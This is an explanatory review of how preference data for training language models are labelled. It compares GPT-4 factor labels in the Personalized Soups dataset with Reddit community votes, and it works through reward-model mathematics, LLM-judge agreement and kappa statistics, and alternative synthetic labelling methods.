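# Preference data labelled by GPT-4 along stated factors, and how well it matches human community preferences

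## Preference data, factors and language-model judges

Preference data record which of two answers to the same prompt someone preferred. Developers train language models on these data so that the models produce answers people like. People's tastes differ, so researchers who want models to suit different tastes need data that show those differences. In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) wrote down qualities on which tastes might differ, such as being easy for a schoolchild to understand, and had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 pick which of two answers better fitted the stated quality. In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) used votes people had already cast on comments in Reddit's topic forums ("subreddits").

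Kumar and colleagues contrasted the earlier data, which they described as synthetic, with GPT-4 acting as judge, with their own, which they described as natural preferences that already existed. They argue for votes on the grounds that preferences are often implicit. Members of a subreddit generally don't explain their upvotes, and a person may be unable to put a preference into words, in which case a list of stated qualities will probably miss it. The argument for GPT-4 is mostly practical. Synthetic labels aren't necessarily wrong, and GPT-4's might well match what people would have chosen. Votes are also imperfect, since they are only a proxy for what a community prefers.

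### How a preference pair trains a model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that marks one response as preferred. Annotators sometimes also record how strongly they prefer it. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on training with human feedback, mentions an eight-point scale from the early work on Anthropic's Claude, running from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. According to Lambert, almost everyone collapses such scales to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which discards the strength of the preference.

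A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward r. Developers usually fit it with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the model currently gives response A a reward of 1.5 and response B a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeller prefers A. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the recorded label. If the label is A, the loss is 0.31. If the label is B, which the model gave only a 27% chance, the loss is 1.31, and a much larger update moves the two rewards closer together. Rewards of 10 and 9 would give the same 73%, because the prediction depends only on the difference.

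The formula also applies when labellers disagree. If 70 out of 100 people prefer A, the best-fitting reward difference is the logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85. If they split evenly, it is zero, even if each person had a clear favourite. Both projects object to this. Kumar and colleagues argue that ordinary preference training aims at a hypothetical "average" user, so they give the model the name of the subreddit along with the prompt. The same two responses can then get a different reward difference in each community.

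In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It trains the language model on the reward model's loss, with the reward replaced by β log(p(y|x) / p_ref(y|x)), where p is the probability the language model gives to response y for prompt x, p_ref is the probability under a frozen copy from before preference training, and β is a constant set by the developer. Training therefore raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. Jang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, and Kumar and colleagues used DPO. Both methods treat every label as correct, so a wrong label influences training as much as a right one.

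### Judges in place of annotators

Lambert estimates that a typical contract for several batches of human preference data costs about $500,000, and much of the data in the first batches is thrown out while the buyer and vendor work out what they want. An LLM judge is a cheaper alternative. It is a language model that receives the prompt, the candidate responses and an instruction, and returns a verdict. In their survey *From Generation to Judgment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write this as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, the Cs are the candidates and R is a score, a ranking or a selection. In preference labelling, the judge selects one of two candidates.

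*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) did the most to establish the practice of using language models as judges. It describes human evaluation as "exceptionally slow and costly" and tests whether GPT-4 could stand in for it. Six models answered 80 two-turn questions on tasks including writing, roleplay, maths and coding. Fifty-eight people, most of them graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers, and GPT-4 judged the pairs as well. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human on 85% of votes, and two humans agreed with each other on 81%. GPT-4's agreement rate was 87% on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two anonymous chatbots.

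Those percentages became the standard justification for using LLM judges, but they exclude ties. Leaving out ties removed more than a third of the first-turn comparisons between GPT-4 and humans (859 of 1,343 remained). With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with humans 66% of the time, and humans agreed with each other 63% of the time. Agreement between GPT-4 and humans also depended heavily on which models had written the answers. It was about 70% when the two models were close in quality and nearly 100% when one was far better, so a large part of the reported agreement comes from pairs that were easy to judge.

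*AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for testing training methods with simulated feedback, reported a similar result. Its cheap simulated annotators agreed closely with the majority vote of three crowdworkers. The researchers had selected 16 of 34 crowdworkers who agreed with the researchers' own labels more than 70% of the time. This is a sensible quality check, but it also makes the human standard more uniform than people at large, which is a drawback for studying differences in taste.

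### Factor labels and overall preferences

Zheng and colleagues asked which answer was better overall, and acknowledged that this combines accuracy, relevance and creativity into one measure. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4 label pairs by single factors for their personalised models and by general quality for an ordinary RLHF baseline. A factor label marks the response that better meets one stated factor, which may not be the better response overall.

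One answer to why the sky is blue might use a bouncing-ball analogy, while another derives how scattering depends on wavelength. *Personalized Soups* includes the factors "easy for an elementary school student", which should favor the analogy, and "only a PhD student in the field could follow it", which should favor the derivation, so the overall preference depends on who is asking.

Jang and colleagues treat a person's overall reward as a weighted sum of rewards for separate factors. Suppose that, under this model, the analogy beats the derivation by 2 points on simplicity and loses by 3 on informativeness. A reader who weighs the factors equally prefers the derivation (2 − 3 = −1), while one who counts simplicity double prefers the analogy (4 − 3 = +1). The label "the analogy is simpler" is correct for both readers. So a mismatch between factor labels and people's votes need not be a mistake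 by GPT-4. The voters may weigh the factor lightly, or care about something not on the list. For the same reason, 85% agreement on overall quality is only weak evidence of how well GPT-4 applies a particular factor.

### Repeatable labels and correct labels

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, borrow the distinction between reliability and validity from the social sciences. Reliability concerns random error, and a judge is reliable if it gives the same label when it gets the same pair again or gets the two responses in the other order. Validity concerns systematic error, and a judge is valid if its labels measure the preference they are supposed to measure. They argue that researchers have studied the reliability of LLM judges far more than their validity.

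A judge can give very repeatable scores that have poor validity. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had the small open model LLaMA-3-8B score 300 responses three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. It gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses. Yet its scores correlated only 0.275 with the average rating of nine people and were 23 points too high on average. This is a small study of a weak judge, and all the responses came from a very old and limited model, so the size of the gap won't carry over to GPT-4. But with any judge, including GPT-4, repeating a measurement averages out random error without removing a constant bias.

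A judge can also be repeatable partly because of its settings. Developers can lower a model's "temperature", the randomness with which it picks words. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, cite studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. In their own tests at temperature 0, the model Qwen 3 8B was nearly perfectly repeatable on a set of pairs with objectively correct answers, but reversing the order of the two responses changed its verdict on 37% of them. Zheng and colleagues had found the same problem with GPT-4, which gave the same verdict after a swap in only 65% of cases when the two answers were deliberately similar. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised this to 77.5%, but Zheng and colleagues left them out of their main experiments, partly because high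 consistency "may not imply high accuracy".

Checking a judge's validity requires a standard outside the judge, and most early studies used human ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that this check is only as good as the ratings are valid, and that researchers have often collected them with vague instructions and shifting definitions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) further argues that when people have no settled view and answer only because they were asked, a judge's agreement with their answers is not meaningful.

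### Agreement corrected for chance

Raw agreement flatters any judge, because two coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each source picks each option. When there are two options and both sources pick each one half the time, p_e is 0.5. Agreement of 70% then gives a kappa of (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.40, and agreement of 58% gives 0.08 / 0.50 = 0.16. In this balanced case, a judge with a kappa of 0.16 agrees with the human as often as one that copies the human's choice on 16% of pairs and picks at random on the rest.

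When the labels favor one response position, the same percentage agreement can be much closer to chance. If both sources pick the first response 80% of the time, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so 70% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.06.

The treatment of ties also affects agreement figures. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, including models from 2026, on the human votes from MT-Bench, the 80-question set of Zheng and colleagues. The judges agreed with the humans on 79% to 85% of pairs, with kappas between 0.38 and 0.51. Norman and colleagues use the gap between the two measures to show how much raw agreement overstates a judge's skill. Raw agreement does overstate it, but the two measures don't seem to cover the same pairs. The percentages leave out pairs that humans called a tie, whereas the kappas appear to count them. With two equally common choices, 85% agreement would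 give a kappa of 0.70. With ties as a third option and all three equally common, chance agreement is a third, and the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 gives a kappa of 0.49, within the range for the 21 judges. So 85% and 0.49 can describe much the same performance, and a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were handled.

### Three human standards

Kappa still needs somebody to compare the judge with, and for synthetic factor labels there are three candidates.

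In the closest comparison, researchers give crowdworkers the same instruction as GPT-4 and check whether they pick the same response. This tests whether GPT-4 interprets "easy for a child" the way people do, regardless of whether those people want a simple answer.

A judge can also be measured against the individual it simulates. The judge gets a description of a person, or a set of their stated tastes, and predicts what they would choose. Only that person can say whether the prediction was right, because other people reading the same description would also be guessing.

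The remaining standard is the vote of a community, as in the Reddit data. The community chooses collectively, and nobody has to state a factor.

A label can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, GPT-4 and every crowdworker might agree that the bouncing-ball answer is simpler, while a physics subreddit votes for the derivation. The label is still correct about simplicity, but it becomes an error if someone uses it to train a model to predict what the subreddit prefers.

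## How GPT-4 labelled the Personalized Soups data

For *Personalized Soups*, a language model wrote two answers to each prompt under the same stated preference, and GPT-4 chose the answer that fitted the preference better. Jang and colleagues also trained their reward models on comparisons that GPT-4 did not label.

### Prompts, preferences and candidate answers

The 10,000 prompts came from GPT4-Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with GPT-4's answers. Jang and colleagues chose three factors and wrote two opposed preferences for each, which the table gives in short form. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) removed duplicates from the released data and counted the comparisons for each preference. The last column shows their counts.

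| Factor | Code | Preferred response | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | P1A | Easy for an elementary school student | 8,959 |
| Expertise | P1B | Only a PhD student in the field could understand it | 9,069 |
| Informativeness | P2A | Concise and to the point | 8,239 |
| Informativeness | P2B | Very informative, with no background missing | 8,626 |
| Style | P3A | Friendly, witty and funny, like a close friend | 9,356 |
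| Style | P3B | Unfriendly | 9,222 |

Each preference is a sentence that begins "Generate/Choose a response". The "generate" version went to Tulu-30B, an open model based on Meta's LLaMA, which wrote the answers, and the "choose" version went to GPT-4. Jang and colleagues then trained the smaller Tulu-7B, so their reward models learned from Tulu-30B's answers and later scored Tulu-7B's.

GPT-4 compared two answers written to satisfy the same preference. For "easy for an elementary school student", it had to choose the simpler of two deliberately simple answers, which is much harder than telling a bouncing-ball analogy from a derivation. The same model also wrote both answers from the same instruction, so the 70% agreement that Zheng and colleagues found for closely matched models is a better guide here than their headline 85%, although both figures measure agreement on overall quality.

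### Four comparisons, one verdict from GPT-4

When Jang and colleagues trained a reward model only on pairs of this sort, it proved less robust in the reinforcement learning that followed. So they added two more responses, a "neutral" one and a "negative" one, and gave the reward model four comparisons for each prompt:

- positive 1 against positive 2, with GPT-4 choosing the winner
- positive over neutral
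- positive over negative
- neutral over negative

The paper's text doesn't define "neutral" or "negative". The most natural reading is that Tulu wrote the neutral answer with no preference in its prompt and the negative answer with the opposing preference. In that case, a PhD-level answer would be the negative for "easy for an elementary school student". "Negative" could also mean any answer that lacks the preferred quality.

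On either reading, how the responses were generated determines the last three labels. Jang and colleagues say that GPT-4 made only the first decision. They also picked at random which positive response to compare with the neutral and negative ones, so a response that GPT-4 had rejected could still be labelled the winner in the next comparison.

If the four comparisons count equally, GPT-4 determines a quarter of the training labels, so a 20% error rate in its verdicts would make 5% of all labels wrong. Errors in the other three quarters occur when the writing model didn't follow its prompt or the prompt made no difference. For example, a model will probably give a child-friendly answer to a question about which language people speak in Argentina with or without instructions, and the label "positive over neutral" is then close to arbitrary.

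One sample output in *Personalized Soups* shows an instruction that failed. The response, to the question whether a banana is a fruit or a herb, was for a user who wanted elementary, informative and unfriendly answers, but it ends with a cheerful offer of further help. A label based on the instruction alone would count this answer as unfriendly. The sample comes from the finished Tulu-7B models, so it illustrates the kind of error but doesn't indicate how often Tulu-30B made it.

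The three constructed comparisons are also coarser than GPT-4's. They mostly show whether an answer is friendly at all, whereas GPT-4 judged which of two friendly answers was friendlier. A reward model could learn the coarse distinction well and the fine one badly. If it got 95% of the constructed comparisons right and only 60% of GPT-4's, its overall accuracy would still be 86%.

### The released data, as later users describe them

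The counts in the table add up to 53,471. One GPT-4 verdict for each prompt and preference would give 60,000, and all four comparisons would give about 240,000, so the release looks like the set of GPT-4's own verdicts, minus duplicates and gaps. This is an inference from the totals, but it is consistent with Li and colleagues' statement that GPT-4 annotated the comparisons.

Li and colleagues also say that Tulu-7B generated the responses, whereas Jang and colleagues name Tulu-30B. Jang and colleagues are probably right about their own data, and they mention elsewhere that one of their baselines passes Tulu-30B's outputs to Tulu-7B. The discrepancy matters because it affects whether the reward models were trained on the kind of text they would later score.

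Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, report 53,000 samples and six users, but they also describe eight combinations of preferences and say that prompts with different combinations produced the paired responses. Jang and colleagues describe one preference at a time. Dong and colleagues also find that the simulated users disagree on practically every pair. This requires several users to have judged the same two responses, but Jang and colleagues don't mention any such shared pairs.

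Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2024) built new pairs from the same responses in *BAPO*, a paper on what models forget during personalisation. For each pair, they took a response that fitted one preference as the chosen one and a response from another preference as the rejected one. With five other preferences, 10,000 prompts yield at most 50,000 pairs per preference, and they report 47,000 to 49,000. GPT-4 did not compare any of these pairs directly on the factor in question, so a response written to be concise is chosen over one written to be friendly even if the friendly one is shorter.

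*PersonaVLM* (2026), which presents a personalised model for text and images, uses the data as a test with 600 cases for each factor. Each case has a prompt, a profile and two responses, one that fits the profile and one that doesn't. This contrast is again easier than the one GPT-4 labelled, where both responses aimed at the same preference. Scores "on P-Soups" can therefore come from quite different tasks, and a high score does not necessarily mean that a model reproduces GPT-4's finer judgements.

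### From three factors to eight simulated users

Choosing one preference from each factor gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, which Jang and colleagues treat as eight users. User ABA, for instance, wants elementary, informative and friendly answers. Each of GPT-4's training labels concerns a single preference rather than a combination, so Li and colleagues treat the data as coming from six users with one preference each.

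Jang and colleagues used the eight users to compare finished models. They took 50 open-ended prompts from the existing Koala test set and removed any wording that already asked for, say, an elementary-level answer. Each pair of models then answered the 50 prompts for all eight users, giving 400 comparisons. GPT-4 judged these, and 24 crowdworkers did a smaller parallel evaluation. GPT-4's prompt included three worked examples, one of them a tie because neither response reflected the preference.

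The judge never decides which answer a simulated user would like better overall. It gives a separate verdict on each of the user's three preferences, and a formula combines them:

score = H₁ + H₂ + H₃, where each H is +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss

A positive score counts as a win for the first model, a negative score as a loss and zero as a tie.

One of the 50 prompts is "Explain sarcoidosis to me", which asks about an inflammatory disease. Suppose, for user ABA, model X gives a short, chatty answer and Y gives a slightly drier one that also covers symptoms, diagnosis and treatment. The sizes in the last column are invented to show what the rule leaves out.

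| Preference | Verdict for X | Size of X's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | +1 | +0.2 |
| Informative | −1 | −3.0 |
| Friendly | +1 | +0.2 |
| Total | +1, so X wins | −2.6, so Y is better |

X wins because it is slightly simpler and slightly friendlier, although it leaves out most of what the user would need to know. If the judge had called friendliness a tie, the score would have been 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, an overall tie. The sum of the three factor scores is always odd when no factor is tied, so an overall tie requires a tie on at least one factor.

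The final win rate is wins divided by wins plus losses, ignoring ties. Jang and colleagues' method trains a separate model for each preference and averages the models' parameters. In one GPT-4 evaluation, they compared it with a single model trained on all eight preference combinations. Their method had 174 wins, 154 losses and 72 ties, so its win rate was 53%, though it won only 43.5% of the 400 comparisons.

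### What the design takes for granted

The design depends on whether each sentence captures the preference behind it. "Only a PhD student could understand" is presumably meant to describe a reader who wants expert detail, but taken literally it favours answers that are hard to follow. In the banana example, the response for the user who wants expert, informative and unfriendly answers is a confusing discussion of taxonomy, which concludes that a banana would be a herbaceous perennial "rather than a fruit". Few people without a botany degree could follow it, so it arguably satisfies the factor, but it would be of little use to a botanist.

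The paired preferences aren't always opposites either. Conciseness concerns length and informativeness concerns coverage, so a good short answer can be both concise and informative. Lee and colleagues relabel this factor "Verbosity", which makes the two preferences closer to opposites but changes the meaning of the second. An adult who wants a clear answer at the level of a newspaper article falls between the two expertise preferences.

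Adding up separate verdicts also assumes that the factors are independent, which they probably aren't. Chatty answers tend to use simpler words, and responses that explain all the background are often easier for beginners. If one feature of a response helps it on two factors, the rule counts that feature twice.

As a further simplification, the experiments in *Personalized Soups* weight all active preferences equally, although the paper's weighted sum allows unequal weights. For the single model trained on all eight combinations, Jang and colleagues scored each answer three times, once per preference, and averaged the scores. They found that one reward model for all the preferences worked better here than several separate ones, and suspected that rewards from separate models were hard to put on a common scale. This is plausible because the Bradley–Terry formula fits differences between rewards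 within a factor and doesn't determine how a point of simplicity compares with a point of friendliness.

Each simulated user keeps the same three preferences whatever the question. The test prompts include one about the language of Argentina and another asking for an explanation of the finite element method, a technique for solving engineering equations numerically. Plenty of people would want one sentence for the first and several paragraphs for the second, so a fixed preference for concise answers probably doesn't describe many real users.

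### Declared or implicit preferences

Jang and colleagues work with stated preferences partly because they want users to control which qualities a model's answers have and how much personal information they share. Someone who wants concise answers can ask for them, so a company doesn't need their age, job or chat history to guess that preference. The method suits this aim because it combines the models for the chosen preferences at the moment of use, so users who change their minds can choose different preferences.

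Personalized Soups also acknowledges that what it calls "declarative" personalisation is limited, because real people may not fit a list that researchers drew up in advance, and their tastes change. Its response is to make new preferences easy to add. Adding "sassy" and "sarcastic" to the style factor raised the number of combinations to sixteen but required training only two more models, whereas the rival approach had to train again on all sixteen. This makes the list easier to extend, but it doesn't help a user who can't say what is missing from it. The new styles also somewhat weaken the idea that the preferences are opposed, because close friends can be friendly and sarcastic at once.

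Kumar and colleagues object that many preferences are implicit, and they point to recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. Early versions relied on separable or interpretable features of users and items, but methods that learned their own numerical representations from behaviour later surpassed them. The analogy has some force, but recommender systems mostly rank existing items, whereas a chatbot user can ask for a different answer. Some community preferences are also quite explicit. According to Kumar and colleagues, the subreddit r/AskHistorians expects detailed academic answers with cited sources, while r/History doesn't enforce such rules. A stated factor could capture that difference, although "very informative" wouldn't fully capture it because it doesn't mention sources.

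Li and colleagues share the objection and tested an alternative. Their system learns a set of numbers for each user from that user's past choices and feeds it to the model along with the prompt. They trained it on the *Personalized Soups* data without showing it the preference sentences. With GPT-4 as judge, it beat plain Tulu-7B in 70% of contests on average, even though Tulu-7B had the relevant sentence in its prompt. The win rate ranged from 90% for concise answers to 48% for very informative ones. But plain Tulu-7B had no preference training, and every label in the data came from a preference sentence. The result therefore shows that a model can learn a preference from comparisons alone, but not whether people have important preferences that they can't state.

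Li and colleagues also ran a better test, with real people's preferences. They used PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries, who described their preferences and then chose between responses. Models with the learned numbers won 62% to 66% of comparisons against a model that had only the users' descriptions of themselves. This slightly favours Kumar and colleagues' view. The test used 76 samples from 20 people, GPT-4o judged the responses, and ties counted as wins for both sides. For ten of the 20 people, the system also had no past choices to learn from, so their implicit tastes can't explain its success with them.

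Learning from choices also gives users less of the control that Jang and colleagues wanted them to have. A user can delete "concise" from a list of preferences, but can't easily tell what a set of learned numbers represents about them, or correct it if it is wrong.

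## Other ways of producing preference labels by factor

In *Personalized Soups*, GPT-4 compared two answers on one stated preference. Other researchers have had a model score each answer separately, write an answer to fit a label chosen in advance, judge answers for a stated situation, or choose on behalf of a described person. These methods assign the label at different steps, so their errors have different causes.

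### Scores turned into preferences

UltraFeedback, a dataset that Cui and colleagues released in 2023, has four responses to each prompt. GPT-4 scored every response on helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Researchers can turn these scores into preference pairs. Four responses make six pairs, so the 16 scores for one prompt give up to 24 factor labels.

Poddar and colleagues (2024) used the scores to build simulated users in a dataset called UltraFeedback-P. According to *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025), each user follows one aspect and ignores the rest, so a "helpfulness" user always prefers the response with the higher helpfulness score.

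Suppose response X scores 5 on helpfulness and 3 on honesty, and response Y scores 3 and 5. A helpfulness user prefers X and an honesty user prefers Y. The same scores can also represent someone who cares about both. If w is the weight on helpfulness and 1 − w the weight on honesty, then:

score(X) = 5w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 2w

score(Y) = 3w + 5(1 − w) = 5 − 2w

X leads by 4w − 2, so the label flips at w = 0.5, and GPT-4 doesn't have to judge anything again.

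| Weight on helpfulness | X's lead | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +2.0 | X |
| 0.6 | +0.4 | X |
| 0.5 | 0 | Tie |
| 0.0 | −2.0 | Y |

Mixed weights make the label more sensitive to scoring errors. Suppose X deserved only a 4 for helpfulness. The user with w = 1 still prefers X by one point, but for the user with w = 0.6, X's lead of 0.4 becomes a deficit of 0.2, so the label is wrong. Weighting also needs a common scale for the two aspects, as it did in *Personalized Soups*. UltraFeedback-P avoids this problem by giving each user a single aspect, but the resulting users are rather odd, since a helpfulness user would accept any amount of dishonesty for a slightly more helpful answer.

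One remedy for fragile labels is to require a minimum gap between the two responses' scores. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *RMBoost*, took the best and worst response to each UltraFeedback prompt and kept the pair only if their overall scores differed by at least 1.5 points. This probably removes many wrong labels, but also many of the close choices on which people's tastes would differ.

The amount of disagreement in UltraFeedback-P is partly a result of filtering and doesn't show how often real people disagree. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which all users agreed, so the groups in their two-group version always disagree. Choi and colleagues built their own two-group version from the four-group data and kept pairs on which the two groups agreed. A reward model with no information about the user reached 75% accuracy on those pairs, 50% on the disputed ones and 62% overall.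 These averages imply that the helpfulness and honesty users agreed on nearly half of the test pairs, even though the pool excluded pairs on which all four groups agreed.

### Labels chosen before the response

Shen and colleagues propose RMBoost, a method that fixes the preference label before the second response is written. A language model first writes one response. The researchers then choose a label for the second, "more preferred" or "less preferred", and give the model its first response, the label and a list of aspects such as relevance, factuality and completeness. The model picks a few of these aspects and writes a second response that is better or worse on them. In one example, the first response is a summary and the model writes a second version with worse coverage and accuracy, so the original becomes the chosen response and the new version the rejected one.

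This removes the need for a judge's verdict. Shen and colleagues argue that judges make many of their mistakes when they have to weigh several aspects at once, but that models are good at following an instruction to make a text better or worse. They trained reward models on different labels and tested them on pairs that people had labelled. The table shows the accuracy of one small reward model. Google's PaLM 2-L produced the synthetic data.

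| Training labels | Question answering | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 63.7% | 74.6% |
| LLM judge | 56.3% | 68.8% |
| RMBoost | 61.3% | 71.5% |
| Human and RMBoost | 68.0% | 77.3% |

Human labels did best, followed by RMBoost's and then the judge's. The responses also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the accuracy of the labels. The table omits a third test, on UltraFeedback, which Shen and colleagues describe as human-rated although its scores come from GPT-4.

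The method is also cheap. With GPT-4 as the writer, the synthetic summarisation data cost about $149 at the prices of April 2024.

This method can mislabel a pair when the model misses its instruction. For example, a model told to make the derivation of why the sky is blue less complete might delete a digression. Most readers would find the new version better, but it would be labelled as worse, and no judge compares the two versions to catch the error.

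Shen and colleagues offer an optional check, in which a language model compares the finished responses and the researchers drop any pair where its preference contradicts the label. The check removed about 25% of RMBoost's pairs, but less than 5% of those from RLCD, an older method that writes one response from a "good" prompt and the other from a "bad" one. Some of the contradictions may be the judge's mistakes, which RMBoost was designed to avoid, so the 25% isn't the error rate of the model that wrote the responses. Skipping the check lowered accuracy by 0.6 points on question answering and made no difference on summarisation. Most of the dropped pairs may therefore have been harmless, although these tests mixed synthetic with human data, which could have hidden the effect of bad labels.

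Shen and colleagues also argue formally that RMBoost biases training less than a judge does. They treat training on synthetic data as training on real data with some examples weighted too heavily. The excess weight grows without limit as the probability that the label is correct approaches zero. In the formula for RMBoost, they cancel this probability out. Cancelling it is reasonable if the model writing the response followed its instruction. If it didn't, the label RMBoost assigned does as much damage as a judge's wrong label.

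RMBoost also labels only which response is better overall. To get a factor label, a developer would have to choose one aspect and record it. Even then, other qualities can change too, since a less complete answer is usually more concise. PrefPalette, a method for modelling community preferences, similarly rewrites Reddit comments to vary one attribute.

*Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) generates dilemmas in which each option fits one of two conflicting preferences. Annotators confirmed over 98% of the labels in a sample of 200 scenarios. They checked labels they were shown, which is easier than choosing their own and may have biased them towards agreeing.

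### Labels that depend on context

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, label pairs according to a stated context, such as who is asking or why. They too use the question of why the sky is blue, with "Be scientific" and "Explain like I'm five" as contexts, and they split a model's error into two parts. Let d(c) be the true difference in value between two responses in context c, and m(c) the difference the model predicts. If the true context is c and the model assumes g, then:

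|d(c) − m(g)| ≤ |d(c) − m(c)| + |m(c) − m(g)|

The first term on the right is the model's error when it is given the context. The second is how much its judgement changes from assuming the wrong context.

Suppose a child asks the question, and the bouncing-ball analogy is truly better by 2 points. If the model were told that a child is asking, it would score the analogy 1.5 points higher, so the first term is 0.5. Instead, it scores the answers as if a physicist were asking and puts the derivation ahead by 2, so the second term is |1.5 − (−2)| = 3.5. Most of the total error of 4 comes from the wrong context, so better judgement within each context would barely help.

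A factor label removes the second term because the factor is the context, so checking whether GPT-4 applies a factor correctly measures only the first term. When a subreddit votes, nobody states the context, so a model that predicts the vote can make both kinds of error. Adding detail to the context doesn't remove the problem. For example, the context "the preferred response is B" makes the judgement trivial, but finding that context is as hard as the original problem.

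Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo build a dataset to test the first term. They started with 42,000 UltraFeedback prompts that had no single correct answer. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two criteria and two responses, so that each response would be preferred under a different criterion. For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one criterion is the use of nutritional facts and history, and the other is discussion of the effect on the food industry. The instructions ruled out direct opposites and superficial criteria such as "simplicity" or "level of detail", which are close to the factors in *Personalized Soups*. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote a scenario for each criterion, such as a student preparing for a business competition. It then reviewed its own work and rejected the weaker cases, which left about 11,000 prompts.

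The criterion GPT-4 Turbo was writing for determines the label, as the instruction does in RMBoost. But each pair of responses appears twice with opposite labels, so a judge that always picks the better-written response is right 50% of the time.

| Judge | Given a criterion | Given a scenario |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, context withheld | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 75% |
| Mistral 7B reward model, trained on this kind of data | 99% | 96% |
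| People, on 100 samples each | 97% | 95% |

The main result is that a small model trained on such pairs used the context better than GPT-4 Turbo did. It had probably also learned something about how GPT-4 Turbo writes these pairs. The people chose without seeing the labels, so their 95% to 97% agreement with the labels is good evidence that the labels are valid. But Pitis and colleagues deliberately made the pairs easy to judge, so these figures don't apply to the closer choices in *Personalized Soups*.

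GPT-4 Turbo scored 15 points lower when it was given a scenario instead of a criterion, while people scored only two points lower. A scenario describes a situation, and the judge must infer what the person in it would want. Ties may explain some of GPT-4 Turbo's errors, since it rated each response separately from 1 to 10.

Models also sometimes ignored the context. Pitis and colleagues told them to rate poor answers higher, which should have pushed their agreement with ordinary human votes from Chatbot Arena well below 50%. Agreement fell to 39% for GPT-4 Turbo, but UltraRM, an open reward model, still agreed with 72% of the votes. A judge that ignored its instructions in this way would label pairs by general quality, whatever factor it was given.

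The Chatbot Arena votes also give some idea of the second term. GPT-4 Turbo matched 72% of the votes with no context and 77% with a context that GPT-4 had guessed from the prompt and responses. It matched 86% when GPT-4 had seen the vote before guessing the context, but that isn't a fair prediction because a context written after the vote can reveal the vote.

*Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025) uses this backward step as a method in its own right. A model takes an existing preference pair and describes one person who might prefer the chosen response and another who might prefer the rejected one. GPT-4o rated 91% of the descriptions by Meta's LLaMA-405B as accurate, and people agreed with GPT-4o's ratings 90% of the time. Even a description that fits the choice may not give the original labeller's reason for it.

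### Choices on behalf of a described person

A model can also label response pairs by role-playing a person. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label their test pairs for five invented user profiles. When the model later scored the same responses for the same profiles, its scores agreed with its earlier labels only 74% of the time. The labelling and scoring procedures differed, so this isn't a clean test of reliability, but it suggests that a profile leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

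*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) introduced ELIP ("Explain Like I Prefer"), a dataset built from 100 open-ended questions. GPT-4o wrote four answers to each question, varying their complexity, length and tone. Given descriptions of eight users, it then picked the answer each user would prefer, making 800 choices in total. The users' preferences combine the three factors from *Personalized Soups*, with "cold and impersonal" replacing "unfriendly".

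In ELIP, GPT-4o weighs a user's three preferences itself, whereas Jang and colleagues used a formula. For example, GPT-4o judges answers to "What is civil engineering?" for a user who wants them to be child-friendly, concise and impersonal. One compares civil engineers to superheroes, which suits a child but isn't impersonal. Another defines the field in a single dry sentence about "infrastructure", which is concise and impersonal but not written for a child. The user's profile doesn't specify which preference matters most, so the label depends on weights that GPT-4o doesn't output.

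A "chosen" answer is also only the best of four. When GPT-4o was given the profile and wrote new answers, an LLM judge preferred them to the chosen ones 85% of the time. No real users checked the ELIP labels. Thonet and colleagues acknowledge that such simple profiles may miss much of what people want, and suggest a study with real participants.

*WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025) simulates real people instead. GPT-4 picked 50 famous people who differ on 11 topics, such as diet and politics, and wrote questions that each might ask an assistant. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, answered the questions without being told who was asking. For each question, the researchers kept four varied answers that a general reward model rated about equally, which makes it harder for GPT-4 to choose by general quality. GPT-4 then predicted which answer the person would like best, through three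 rounds of pairwise comparisons.

Human annotators agreed with 78% of these labels. But the annotators were guessing too, so this shows that GPT-4's idea of a person such as Bernie Sanders often resembles other people's idea of him. GPT-4 had picked Sanders as an example of a liberal, and the labels may well reflect the tastes of liberals in general more than his own. Tang and colleagues suggest collecting labels from the people themselves in future work.

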